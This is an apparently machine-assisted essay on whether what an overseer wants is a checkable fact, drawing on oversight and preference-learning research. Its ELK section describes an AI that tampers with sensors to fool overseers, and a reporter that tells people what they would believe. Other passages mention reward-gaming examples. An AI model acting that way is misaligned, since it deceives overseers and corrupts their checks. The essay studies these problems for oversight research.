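# Is what an overseer wants a fact that can be checked?

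## What it means to say that a want is a fact that can be checked

People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask two kinds of question to judge them. Some are about the world, such as whether a claim in the system's answer is true or whether the code it wrote runs. Others are about a person, such as whether the system did what she meant or what she would approve of. On one natural view, a person's wants are part of the world, so asking what she wants is asking a factual question about her mind. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about that view. Their disagreement matters in practice because a test of an AI system has to treat something as the correct answer.

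For example, Ana asks an AI assistant to find her a flat to rent and says she wants somewhere quiet. She has never thought about how much light a flat should get or what sort of neighbours she would like. The assistant finds a side-street flat that gets about an hour of sun a day.

Once Ana and the checker agree on how many decibels count as quiet, somebody can check whether the street is quiet by standing outside with a sound meter at eight in the morning and again at midnight. To check whether this is the flat she wants, somebody could ask her, watch which listings she opens, or let her live there for a month and ask again. Those methods might give different results, and Ana may have had nothing in mind about light for any of them to find before the assistant mentioned the sun.

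### Overseers and answer keys

Ana is the overseer here, meaning the person whose judgment or wishes are the standard for checking the system's work. Overseers are often users, as she is, but an employee who grades a model's answers for a developer is one too. Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human supervision in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The 2026 paper reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

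One such method splits a task that is hard to judge into parts that people can judge, then combines their verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this method but expresses doubt that it works for fuzzy research tasks. For Ana's flat, the parts might be the noise, the rent, the damp and the length of her commute. After checking these, somebody must still weigh sun against quiet on Ana's behalf to reach an overall verdict.

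Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that, ideally, overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs (that is, approved of them after considering them). This ideal mixes both kinds of question. Whether overseers know what the AI knew is plainly a matter of fact. "Correctly endorsed" is harder to interpret, since it implies that an endorsement can be mistaken, and so that there is something for it to be mistaken about.

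Researchers check a judgment about a factual claim by comparing it with the ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the ground truth. Less specialised raters and an AI system with a search engine then judged the same sentences. Individual raters matched the ground truth 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers sampled the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its valid answers as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy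 to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict.

All of those percentages depend on the answer key. To make it, the team dropped any sentence that even one of the three fact-checkers thought needed no assessment. Raters were to treat an opinion or recommendation as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held, which replaces a question of taste with a question about what most people think. By that rule, "a flat should get plenty of sun" probably counts as accurate, whatever Ana prefers. Jain and colleagues concede that some domains, such as moral reasoning, may have no good source of labels at present. They also hold that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences.

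Later studies on wider sets of tasks found less benefit from combining people and AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried 260 configurations. Even with the best-performing rule in each for choosing between the human and the AI answer, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Their 3,957 items included 800 on alignment and values, but they accepted a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate and experts or a curated key supported them. So the test could include a question about values only if someone had already written down an answer that others accepted as correct.

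### Five things that "what she wants" can mean

Anyone writing such a key for Ana must first say which of several things they are checking. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for an AI system, mostly for the case of one person and one system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Values, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, not what Ana wants. The other five correspond fairly closely to the distinctions below, where considered endorsement is similar to his informed preferences.

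| Target | What a checker looks at | Ana's flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The words she used | A hut two hours from the city passes, because it is quiet |
| Intention | What she meant by the words | Quiet enough to sleep in, and within reach of her job |
| Preference | What she would choose over what, often read off her behaviour | She keeps opening listings for top-floor flats, whatever the street |
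| Considered endorsement | What she approves of once she has thought about it | She views the flat, thinks about the dark kitchen, and still says yes |
| Interest | What is good for her, whatever she thinks of it | No damp, and a rent she can afford |

Gabriel moves down his list by finding a fault in each target. Instructions fail because a system can follow them too literally. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understands what people intend avoids this, but people can base their intentions on bad information or intend things that hurt them.

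A system can observe behaviour, but behaviour is limited evidence of what people want because it covers only the choices they actually meet, and people get used to what they have. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who says that somebody with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile herself to deprivations that a luckier person would resent. If Ana has only ever rented basements, her failure to ask for light may reflect only that experience. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a similar warning about AI assistants, saying that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Ana's silence about light could reflect an underspecified preference or an adaptive one.

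An informed preference is what Ana would want if she were rational and had the relevant information. Gabriel points out that a system can only work this out by applying a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Considered endorsement is the closest thing the real Ana can give in a free afternoon. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core of well-being than about which aims are rational, but Ana's interests don't depend on her approval, so a flat can be good for her even if she doesn't want it.

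### Three strengths of "reduces to facts"

There are three versions of the claim that Ana's wants, in any of these senses, reduce to facts about her. They differ in strength, and people who argue about the claim often have different versions in mind.

The weakest version of the claim is that two people cannot differ in what they want unless something about them or their situations also differs, such as their brains, their histories or the flats on offer. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains it with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the arrangement of molecules. It is still a forgery, because who painted a canvas is not a fact about its molecules. Similarly, if some of what Ana wants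 depends on where she lives and what she has been offered, an exact double of her in another city might want something else. The claim about wants therefore has to mention Ana's situation as well as Ana.

Accepting dependence doesn't commit anyone to much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts that the mind depends in some sense on the physical world, including philosophers who think the mind is a separate substance. Everyone also agrees that reduction requires dependence, but philosophers disagree about whether dependence is enough for reduction.

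A stronger claim is that all the facts about Ana and her situation together determine a single answer to whether she wants this flat. An even stronger claim is that a checker could find that answer, given reasonable time and tools.

Dependence can hold even where there is no single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. On the account it takes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, there is no fact of the matter in such a case, and no measurement or analysis of the word will produce one. Yet tallness still depends strictly on height, since two men of exactly the same height, judged against the same population, cannot differ in whether they are tall. Ana's desire for light could be similar. Her brain might be in a definite state, and it might still be neither true nor false that she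 wants more sun enough to accept a longer commute.

A question can have a single answer that no checker could find. Ana had an exact number of coins in her coat a year ago today, but probably nobody can now find out how many. A want could be impossible to discover in the same way, if the only evidence of it was a passing thought that left no trace. So a checker who finds no answer cannot tell from that alone whether there was one.

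AI systems seem to be poor at a related distinction. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested leading language models on group choice problems. In some, the information about people's preferences was incomplete; in others, no outcome could satisfy the standard criteria even with complete information. They found that the models systematically failed to tell problems with a determined answer from problems without one. An assistant with that weakness might well give Ana a confident recommendation in either case.

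### What a want has to be like for a check to work

If a want is to serve as ground truth in the way that the fact-checkers' verdicts did, three conditions have to hold.

The determinacy condition requires that the question "what does she want?" have one right answer at the time somebody asks it. This adds a time to the single-answer claim. For example, on the day the assistant finds the dark flat, there must already be an answer to whether Ana would give up sunlight for quiet.

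Independence requires that neither the asking nor the system being judged produces the answer. If Ana starts to care about light only because the assistant praised another flat's morning sun, her delight with that flat is poor evidence that the assistant found what she wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, the definition doesn't distinguish a system that respects them from one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want.

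Selection is the choice of which fact about a person counts as what she wants. Ana's instruction, her clicks and her considered view may point to three different flats, and somebody has to decide which of them the assistant should have found. More data about Ana would make each of the three candidates more precise, but it is less clear that it would settle which one counts as what she wants.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) distinguishes a normative problem (deciding what the target of alignment should be), an epistemic problem (determining what people in fact want and what consequences actions will have) and a dynamic problem (the target changes over time). Selection is roughly his normative problem applied to one person, though much of his concern is with groups whose values conflict. Determinacy has no exact counterpart in his scheme, because anyone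 trying to determine what Ana in fact wants already assumes that there is such a fact.

The dynamic problem overlaps with the problem of independence, but each can occur without the other. Ana's tastes may change because she gets a dog, in which case the target has moved but no AI system moved it. A question can also prompt Ana to make up an answer on the spot, which breaks independence even if her tastes are otherwise stable. Both problems occur in what Großmann calls performative target shift, where an AI system's actions influence the preferences by which people will later evaluate it.

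Großmann also recommends that anyone who runs such a check decide beforehand which intention to check against, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. "Intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and if nobody fixes the relevant one in advance, people can describe almost any bad result afterwards as unintended. Ana would therefore write down what she wants on Monday, so that nothing the assistant says on Tuesday can alter the standard. She will certainly list quiet, but writing the list early doesn't settle whether there is anything true for her to write about light, which is again the question of determinacy.

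## The view that a want is a fact about the mind, measured with error

People often guess what others want, and they often find out soon whether they guessed well. Ana's sister might look at the listing for the side-street flat and predict that Ana will be miserable there by November. If Ana moves in and starts looking for somewhere brighter in October, her sister was right. Some people guess better than others, and most guess better about someone they know well, which suggests that there is something for them to be right about.

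On this view, Ana's wish for light is hidden in the same way as her belief about the rent. She can misreport both, and a stranger has to infer both from what she says and does. But nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about what she believes the rent to be. Someone who holds the view can also accept that every method of finding out what she wants is unreliable, because something can exist even if we measure it badly. When an assistant gets Ana's wants wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, and the remedy is better evidence.

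### Learning intentions from feedback

In 2018 this idea became an explicit assumption of a research programme. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that a program learn a reward function from a user's feedback on a system's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which here is meant to represent what the user wants. Developers meanwhile train the system to score highly by that rule, so the method separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

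The programme assumes that developers can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues based this on the intuition that learning what others intend can't be too hard, since most people manage it. They added that machine learning had already worked for fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled data. They didn't measure how accurately anyone learns intentions. The comparison with cats and dogs also gives the assumption limited support, because people who label those pictures mostly agree and can check one another, whereas only Ana can label how much she wants light.

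They also argued that a suitable reward function must exist. If at least one possible history of a system's behaviour counts as aligned, then a rule that rewards the system only for staying within the set of aligned histories is suitable. The argument is sound, but it presupposes that histories divide into aligned and unaligned ones, and so assumes the determinacy condition, that there is a right answer to whether each history is what the user intends.

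A 2018 definition by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also separates a want from somebody's knowledge of it. He called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his example, an assistant buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get what she wanted and was only mistaken about which fruit she preferred.

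This definition suits anyone who thinks of wants as facts, because it treats a mistake about what someone wants as the same kind of mistake as one about when a shop opens. Christiano was more cautious. He thought the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even more problematic than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The definition depends on oranges being the right answer in the example, but it doesn't explain what makes them right.

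### From choices to numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for aligning AI systems. In a common form of it, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. To get from choices to numbers they need a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden number, its utility u, and assumes that people tend to pick the option with more utility but don't always do so:

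P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

Suppose Ana compares flats A and B many times, on different days, and picks A in 75% of the comparisons. Dividing the chance of A by the chance of B cancels their shared denominator, which leaves exp(u(A) − u(B)) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The gap would be 0 if she had picked each flat half the time, and no finite gap would fit if she had picked A every time.

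The model also makes predictions. Suppose Ana also picks B over a third flat, C, in 75% of comparisons. The gap between B and C is then 1.10 too, so the gap between A and C should be about 2.20. This makes the odds of A over C nine to one, so Ana should pick A 90% of the time. If she picks it only 60% of the time, no three utilities can reproduce all her choices. This counts in the view's favour, because her behaviour could contradict the claim that she has one hidden scale of value for flats.

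Even a good fit would leave some questions open. The model measures the gap in units of Ana's own inconsistency, so 1.10 could mean a strong preference and careless clicking or a mild preference and careful clicking. If a developer pools many people's choices, 75% might mean that three-quarters of them always pick A and the rest never do, and then 1.10 would not describe any one person's preference.

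The model treats Ana's inconsistent choices as random noise around a stable utility. Some researchers think much of this error has causes that a better model could include. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for what annotators know and how well they judge, because gaps in knowledge or cognitive biases can make their feedback differ from their "true preferences". This adjustment makes sense only if annotators have true preferences.

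### Assistance games

The clearest formal statement of the view is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which represents what the human cares about. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ, which it updates as it watches the human act.

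In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.48, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot and makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. A robot that expects people to behave like this, and initially treated all values of θ as equally likely, now concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. They are worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50.

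The person in the example does better to make one paperclip and one staple, provided the robot understands this as a sign that she has no strong preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the human does not do best by acting as if the robot weren't there. This makes it harder for a system to infer what people want from their behaviour. The person made a paperclip when she would rather have had a staple, partly to teach the robot, so an observer who took her action at face value would measure her preference wrongly.

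According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own game, set in a Minecraft-like building environment, has about 10^400 possible reward parameters. But the assumption about the human has stayed the same. In the games studied in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), too, the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

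These games meet all three conditions for a workable check because their designers define them that way. θ is determinate because it has a value before anybody acts, and it is independent because neither player can change it. The reward depends on θ by definition, so nobody has to choose which fact about the human counts. If Ana's search for a flat were an assistance game, she would have known from the start how much light mattered to her.

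On this view, Ana could have a definite want that she doesn't know about, just as people sometimes discover they have been hungry for an hour. Leike and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that users may have only an implicit understanding of the objective. In that case, Ana's own reports are another noisy measurement of what she wants, and a model of her has to include the ways she can be wrong about it.

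### When the evaluator has the facts wrong

People often approve of things because they are mistaken about them. If the landlord has painted over the damp, Ana may give the flat a good rating, and a system that takes her rating at face value will learn that she likes damp flats. *RLHS* (2025) argues more generally that training on human feedback goes wrong wherever the human is very uncertain about what is in front of her or what will follow from it. At a viewing, Ana can be wrong about both the condition of the walls and what the neighbours will do at weekends.

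A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that beliefs of this kind affect feedback. Priming people with different beliefs about how capable an AI agent was significantly changed which of the agent's behaviours they preferred. To show why this matters, the paper describes a person choosing between two partial paths. The person might prefer the path that would be best for a perfect agent, but the agent may be imperfect after training, and following that path could then end in catastrophe.

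Somebody who holds this view can say that the people wanted the same thing throughout, such as a safe arrival, and that the priming changed only their beliefs about how to get it. This reading is natural because the priming was about the agent's abilities. It would be harder to defend if a manipulation changed people's preferences without changing their factual beliefs.

The most developed version of the view is meant to correct for the evaluator's false beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent each thing an AI might do by two lists of features, those it has and those the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's values are a fixed set of weights, one for each feature. Her feedback reflects those weights applied to the features she believes are present, but the system needs the result of applying them to the features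 that are actually present.

For example, suppose quiet is worth 2 to Ana and damp is worth −3. She views a quiet, damp flat, believes it is dry because of the fresh paint, and rates it 2. She then rates another quiet, damp flat −1 because she can see the mould. A learner that ignores her beliefs may treat the flats as alike and average the ratings to 0.5. If the learner is given her beliefs, it can infer from the first rating that quiet is worth 2, and from the second that damp is worth −1 − 2 = −3. It can then calculate that the painted flat is worth −1 to her, although she mistakenly rated it 2.

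This doesn't always work, and Lang and Forré's main result is a condition under which it does. Write r for the evaluator's weights, B for the features she believes in and F for the real ones, so that her feedback reveals Br and the system needs Fr. The feedback is enough if any two sets of weights that give the same Br also give the same Fr. In other words, any difference in her values that matters to the true outcomes must show up somewhere in her feedback. If Ana never notices damp in any flat, then weights of −3 and +3 fit her ratings equally well, and the learner has no basis for choosing between avoiding damp and looking for it. In a similar software example from Lang and Forré, two reward functions fit the same feedback, but one of them rewards vulnerabilities in the code.

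The result depends on strong assumptions about the person. Her weights have to be fixed and additive, so that a dark kitchen makes a flat worse for Ana by the same amount whether the flat is quiet or noisy. The learner also has to know what she believes about each thing she evaluates and how her feedback depends on those beliefs.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the learner know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Under what they call belief model covering, the learner may use a broader model than the true one, as long as it can reproduce both her feedback and the real worth of what the AI does. They suggest, as a preliminary proposal, that the internal representations of large AI models could be adapted to stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on people. It shows that a system could in principle interpret mistaken feedback correctly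 if the model's assumptions about the person hold.

### How well language models infer what people meant

If a want is a hidden state, people in different states can write the same words. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a user's text and clicks as noisy signals of hidden beliefs, goals and feelings. A system should then judge an action by its value in each possible state, weighted by how likely that state is. Suppose Ana writes "anything else?" after seeing the side-street flat, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she found it too dark and a 40% chance that she is only curious. If showing her a brighter flat has a value of 5 in the first case and −1 in the second, its expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6. The earlier conversation might shift those probabilities, so a system that looks only at her latest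 message can get them wrong.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, compared this kind of inference with users' own reports. They recruited 1,058 people online and gave each of them two ten-minute sessions with a chatbot on tasks of their own choosing. As they went, the users wrote notes on why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. The chatbot never saw the notes. They collected 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations.

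Three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) then read the conversations and tried to infer what the notes said. Another language model rated each guess's similarity to the real note from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. The models did worse on reactions even though they usually had the user's next message. Jin and colleagues think several reasons or reactions often fit the same conversation equally well, and the right one depends on things the user never mentioned.

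That is a poor result for the models, but it doesn't count against the view that there was something to infer. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. When the models had the notes as well as the conversation, their predictions of the user's next message improved from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point scale. It would be hard to explain this improvement if the notes had no connection to what people wanted.

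Jin and colleagues also used the notes to train a small language model. On a general test of how well models follow instructions, it won 48.1% of comparisons after training on answers rewritten using the notes, against 43.6% after training on answers rewritten using users' follow-up messages. Some of the gain may come just from having more complaints to learn from, and the test didn't measure whether the new answers suited the people who wrote the notes.

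Jin and colleagues describe the notes as "ground-truth user reactions rather than behavioral proxies". The notes serve as an answer key, as fact-checkers' verdicts do, except that the user supplies them herself. But Jin and colleagues warn that asking people to write down their thoughts may sharpen or polarise them, and that the notes leave out anything unconscious. The first warning concerns independence, because the asking may have produced part of the answer. The users also wrote during the conversation, so the notes record what they thought at the time. Ana might have written "lovely and quiet" on the evening she saw the listing and reached a quite different verdict in November.

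In another test, reported in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), the experimenters set the intention themselves instead of relying on the user's word. They wrote messages in which somebody either shares something she has made or asks for criticism of it. They combined sixty objects with eight phrasings of each intention, then tested whether they could read the intention from the model's internal activity on phrasings they had held back. According to the paper's full title, models represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it. If that holds for real users, some of an assistant's apparent misunderstandings are failures to use what it has already inferred.

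*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) instead tests consistency. A model passes if evaluators equally value its responses to any two prompts that share an intention. This detects a model that responds to wording rather than meaning. But a model that misunderstood every version of Ana's request in the same way could pass, so passing doesn't establish that a model knows what she wants.

### Predicting her answer and knowing what she wants

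All of these measurements face the objection that predicting Ana's answers is different from knowing what she wants. Even if a system could predict every answer she would ever give, including a yes to the painted flat if she sees it on a dry morning, it wouldn't follow that she wants that flat. When a witness says that a traffic light was green, we can distinguish predicting her testimony from knowing the light's colour, because a camera might have recorded the light. No camera can record Ana's wants, and the answers that a system learns to predict are the main evidence of them. So the view has to explain what it would mean for her answer to be wrong.

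Defenders of this view can reply that what Ana wants is whatever best explains the whole pattern of her answers and choices, including those she makes when she is better informed. Scientists infer many hidden quantities this way. Ana's yes to the painted flat was an error because it came from a false belief about the walls. We can test that explanation by telling her about the damp and seeing whether she withdraws the yes. She would probably agree that she had been mistaken. This seems to me the right account of the damp case.

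The error is harder to identify when no false belief is involved. Suppose Ana likes the side-street flat on a sunny morning, when she is cheerful, and dislikes it on a wet evening, when she is tired. She knows the same facts about it both times. A modeller can add her mood to the model, and *RLHS* allows a person's internal state to include emotions and attention. The model might then predict both answers perfectly, but that would not show which one is mistaken. Observing more of her choices may not show it either, since there are proofs that the same behaviour fits many different reward functions if nobody knows in advance how the person errs. Somebody could ask Ana which mood she trusts more for choosing a home. But then the standard is what she thinks on reflection, and she may never have thought about it.

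## The view that it is a fact about what the person would say after reflection

One response to Ana's conflicting moods about the side-street flat is to say that she wants whatever she would want if she knew the relevant facts, felt calm and had enough time to think. She may never be in those conditions, but what she would say in them can still be a fact about her now, just as a glass in a museum case is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

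This view also counts Ana's yes to the damp flat as a mistake. It improves on the idea that her answers measure a hidden want, because it doesn't require her to have had anything in mind about light before the assistant found the flat. She might never have thought about light and still be someone who, after a week's thought, would turn down a flat with an hour of sun a day.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed this idea mostly to explain what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces it partly to John Stuart Mill. Mill's test for which of two options does more for a person's well-being is to ask which one she prefers for its own sake, leaving morality aside, when she is fully acquainted with both.

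In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version with, in effect, two Anas. One is the actual Ana, and the other knows everything about herself and her circumstances, vividly as well as accurately, and makes no errors of reasoning. On his view, what is good for the actual Ana is what the informed Ana would want her to want. It matters that the informed Ana is advising someone else, because their needs differ. The informed Ana knows every street in the city and doesn't need a map, but she would want the actual Ana to carry one.

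In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would end up agreeing. According to Sobel, Smith also argued that theories which base reasons on desires cannot explain why a desire about desires should outrank a stronger ordinary one. This challenges Lewis to explain why the smoker's wish should count over his craving, even if the craving is stronger.

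Checking which flat Ana wants requires less agreement than Smith hoped for. It requires only that Ana herself would reach one answer after reflection, even if other people would want different flats.

### Why her improved answer should count

The philosopher David Enoch has questioned whether a view of this kind can justify improving the conditions under which Ana responds. His argument, as Sobel sets it out, compares a person's responses to a watch. We change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Ana's responses determine whether she wants a flat, it is unclear why her rested and informed responses should count for more than her actual ones. Enoch suspects that people prefer the improved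 responses because they already believe that what is good for her doesn't depend on her responses.

Sobel replies that information matters for a simpler reason, which is that it shows the person what the option is really like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, varies the order and keeps her equally hungry for each. These steps don't presuppose a right answer beyond her own liking, and only ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. He adds that somebody who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose ideal conditions, because it is so hard to know what a person would want in them.

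This answer works well for the damp flat, which Ana wrongly believed was dry. It helps less with her moods. Someone testing ice cream can keep a taster equally hungry for each flavour, but somebody must still decide how hungry she should be, and that matters because she may like sorbet best when full and toffee best when starving. Both preferences are accurate responses to the ice cream. Similarly, Ana is equally well informed in both moods, so the reason for giving her information doesn't favour either.

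### Reflection as a target for AI systems

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a version for all of humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky did not assume that they would always agree. He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation becomes unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If half the ways of extrapolating Ana's wishes led to her wanting a sunny flat and half to her wanting a quiet one, her spread on that question would be large and the AI would have little basis for choosing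 between them.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell applied a more modest form of the idea to training in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted AI systems to give the answers people would give after reflection, which may differ from the answers people give straight away. One method they considered is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. They hoped a good debate would quickly lead the judge to the answer she would otherwise need a long time to reach. Whether it does depends on how people reason, so they proposed experiments with people playing the AI debaters.

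### Questions with unambiguous answers

The most detailed attempt to postpone the question of what people want is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on a different problem, how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. The report's example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people.

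A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can produce excellent footage. The predictor must somehow account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

People can label the answers only in easy cases, where a weak AI chose the actions and people could follow everything that happened. Two different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the world into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two reporters' answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

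Better labels alone don't solve this. If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Even if they make none, the two reporters score equally well, so training could produce either. There is also a proof that no training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

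Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. A question is within its scope if it already means something to the person and would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was going on. Whether the diamond is in the room is such a question. They say they are not dealing with the complexity or incoherence of human values.

In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People expect no explanation of this beyond chance, so a reporter may attribute it to chance even if tiny machines in Bob's brain nudged a neuron. Alice then asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. People explain this answer by assuming that Bob knows the capital and is answering honestly. If a machine had replaced the relevant part of his brain and produced the word, it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered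 "Paris" because he learned it at school.

Ana's answer about light could resemble either of Bob's. If she says no because she remembers being miserable during three winters in basements, her answer has a history that a reporter could get right or wrong. If she had no view and said the first thing that came to her, a reporter can say that she said it, but there may be little else to report.

### Passing the question to later selves

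Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow elicitation might still be enough to guide a powerful AI, because people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. In the meantime, they need AI to keep them safe and give them room to become wiser. Judging whether someone is alive, fed and unhurt is much more like checking on the diamond than like working out what she values.

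They turn this into a definition of the AI's goal. Suppose the AI is comparing many plans, each leading to a slightly different Ana tomorrow. In one future she has eaten and slept, and in another she has missed dinner. Today's Ana asks factual questions about these futures and picks the person she would most like to hand the decision to. She will usually pick a version of herself a day later, but she can choose someone else, or even a machine, for example if she is about to die or thinks the other would decide more wisely.

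Her choice is H1, who then picks H2 from the same range of possible futures. H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time. Most of these people don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom each would pick. It then chooses the action it predicts the last person would like best. Each person in the chain judges only what happens to the next one. Today's Ana never has to evaluate a distant future she lacks the concepts to understand, because someone later in the chain will have learned them.

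Christiano and colleagues give four assumptions that the proposal needs:

- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it pursues complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open for them.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Until then, the systems do the basics by present moral standards, and this doesn't get in the way of gaining resources and keeping people safe.
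- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

For the last two, they set the standard at reasoning at least as complex as any in their own report. They offer the definition as a rough illustration that isn't fully precise and may not be desirable. For example, if chance partly governs the world, Ana would be choosing between probabilities of different successors, and somebody would have to decide how to combine those successors' views.

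For Ana's flat, the proposal recommends keeping her options open. An assistant that followed it might look for a three-month lease, make sure the boiler works, and let Ana decide about light next spring. That is sensible advice, but postponing a decision can have drawbacks. The landlord may want an answer by Friday, and three-month leases may be more expensive. The assistant then has to decide how much Ana would give up to keep her options open, which is another question about what she wants now.

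Even if the chain defines a single answer to whether Ana wants the flat, a checker cannot look that answer up on the day the assistant finds the flat. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what distant future people will think. It only has to keep them safe, gain influence on their behalf and use that influence once they have decided.

### What a truthful report about a want would be

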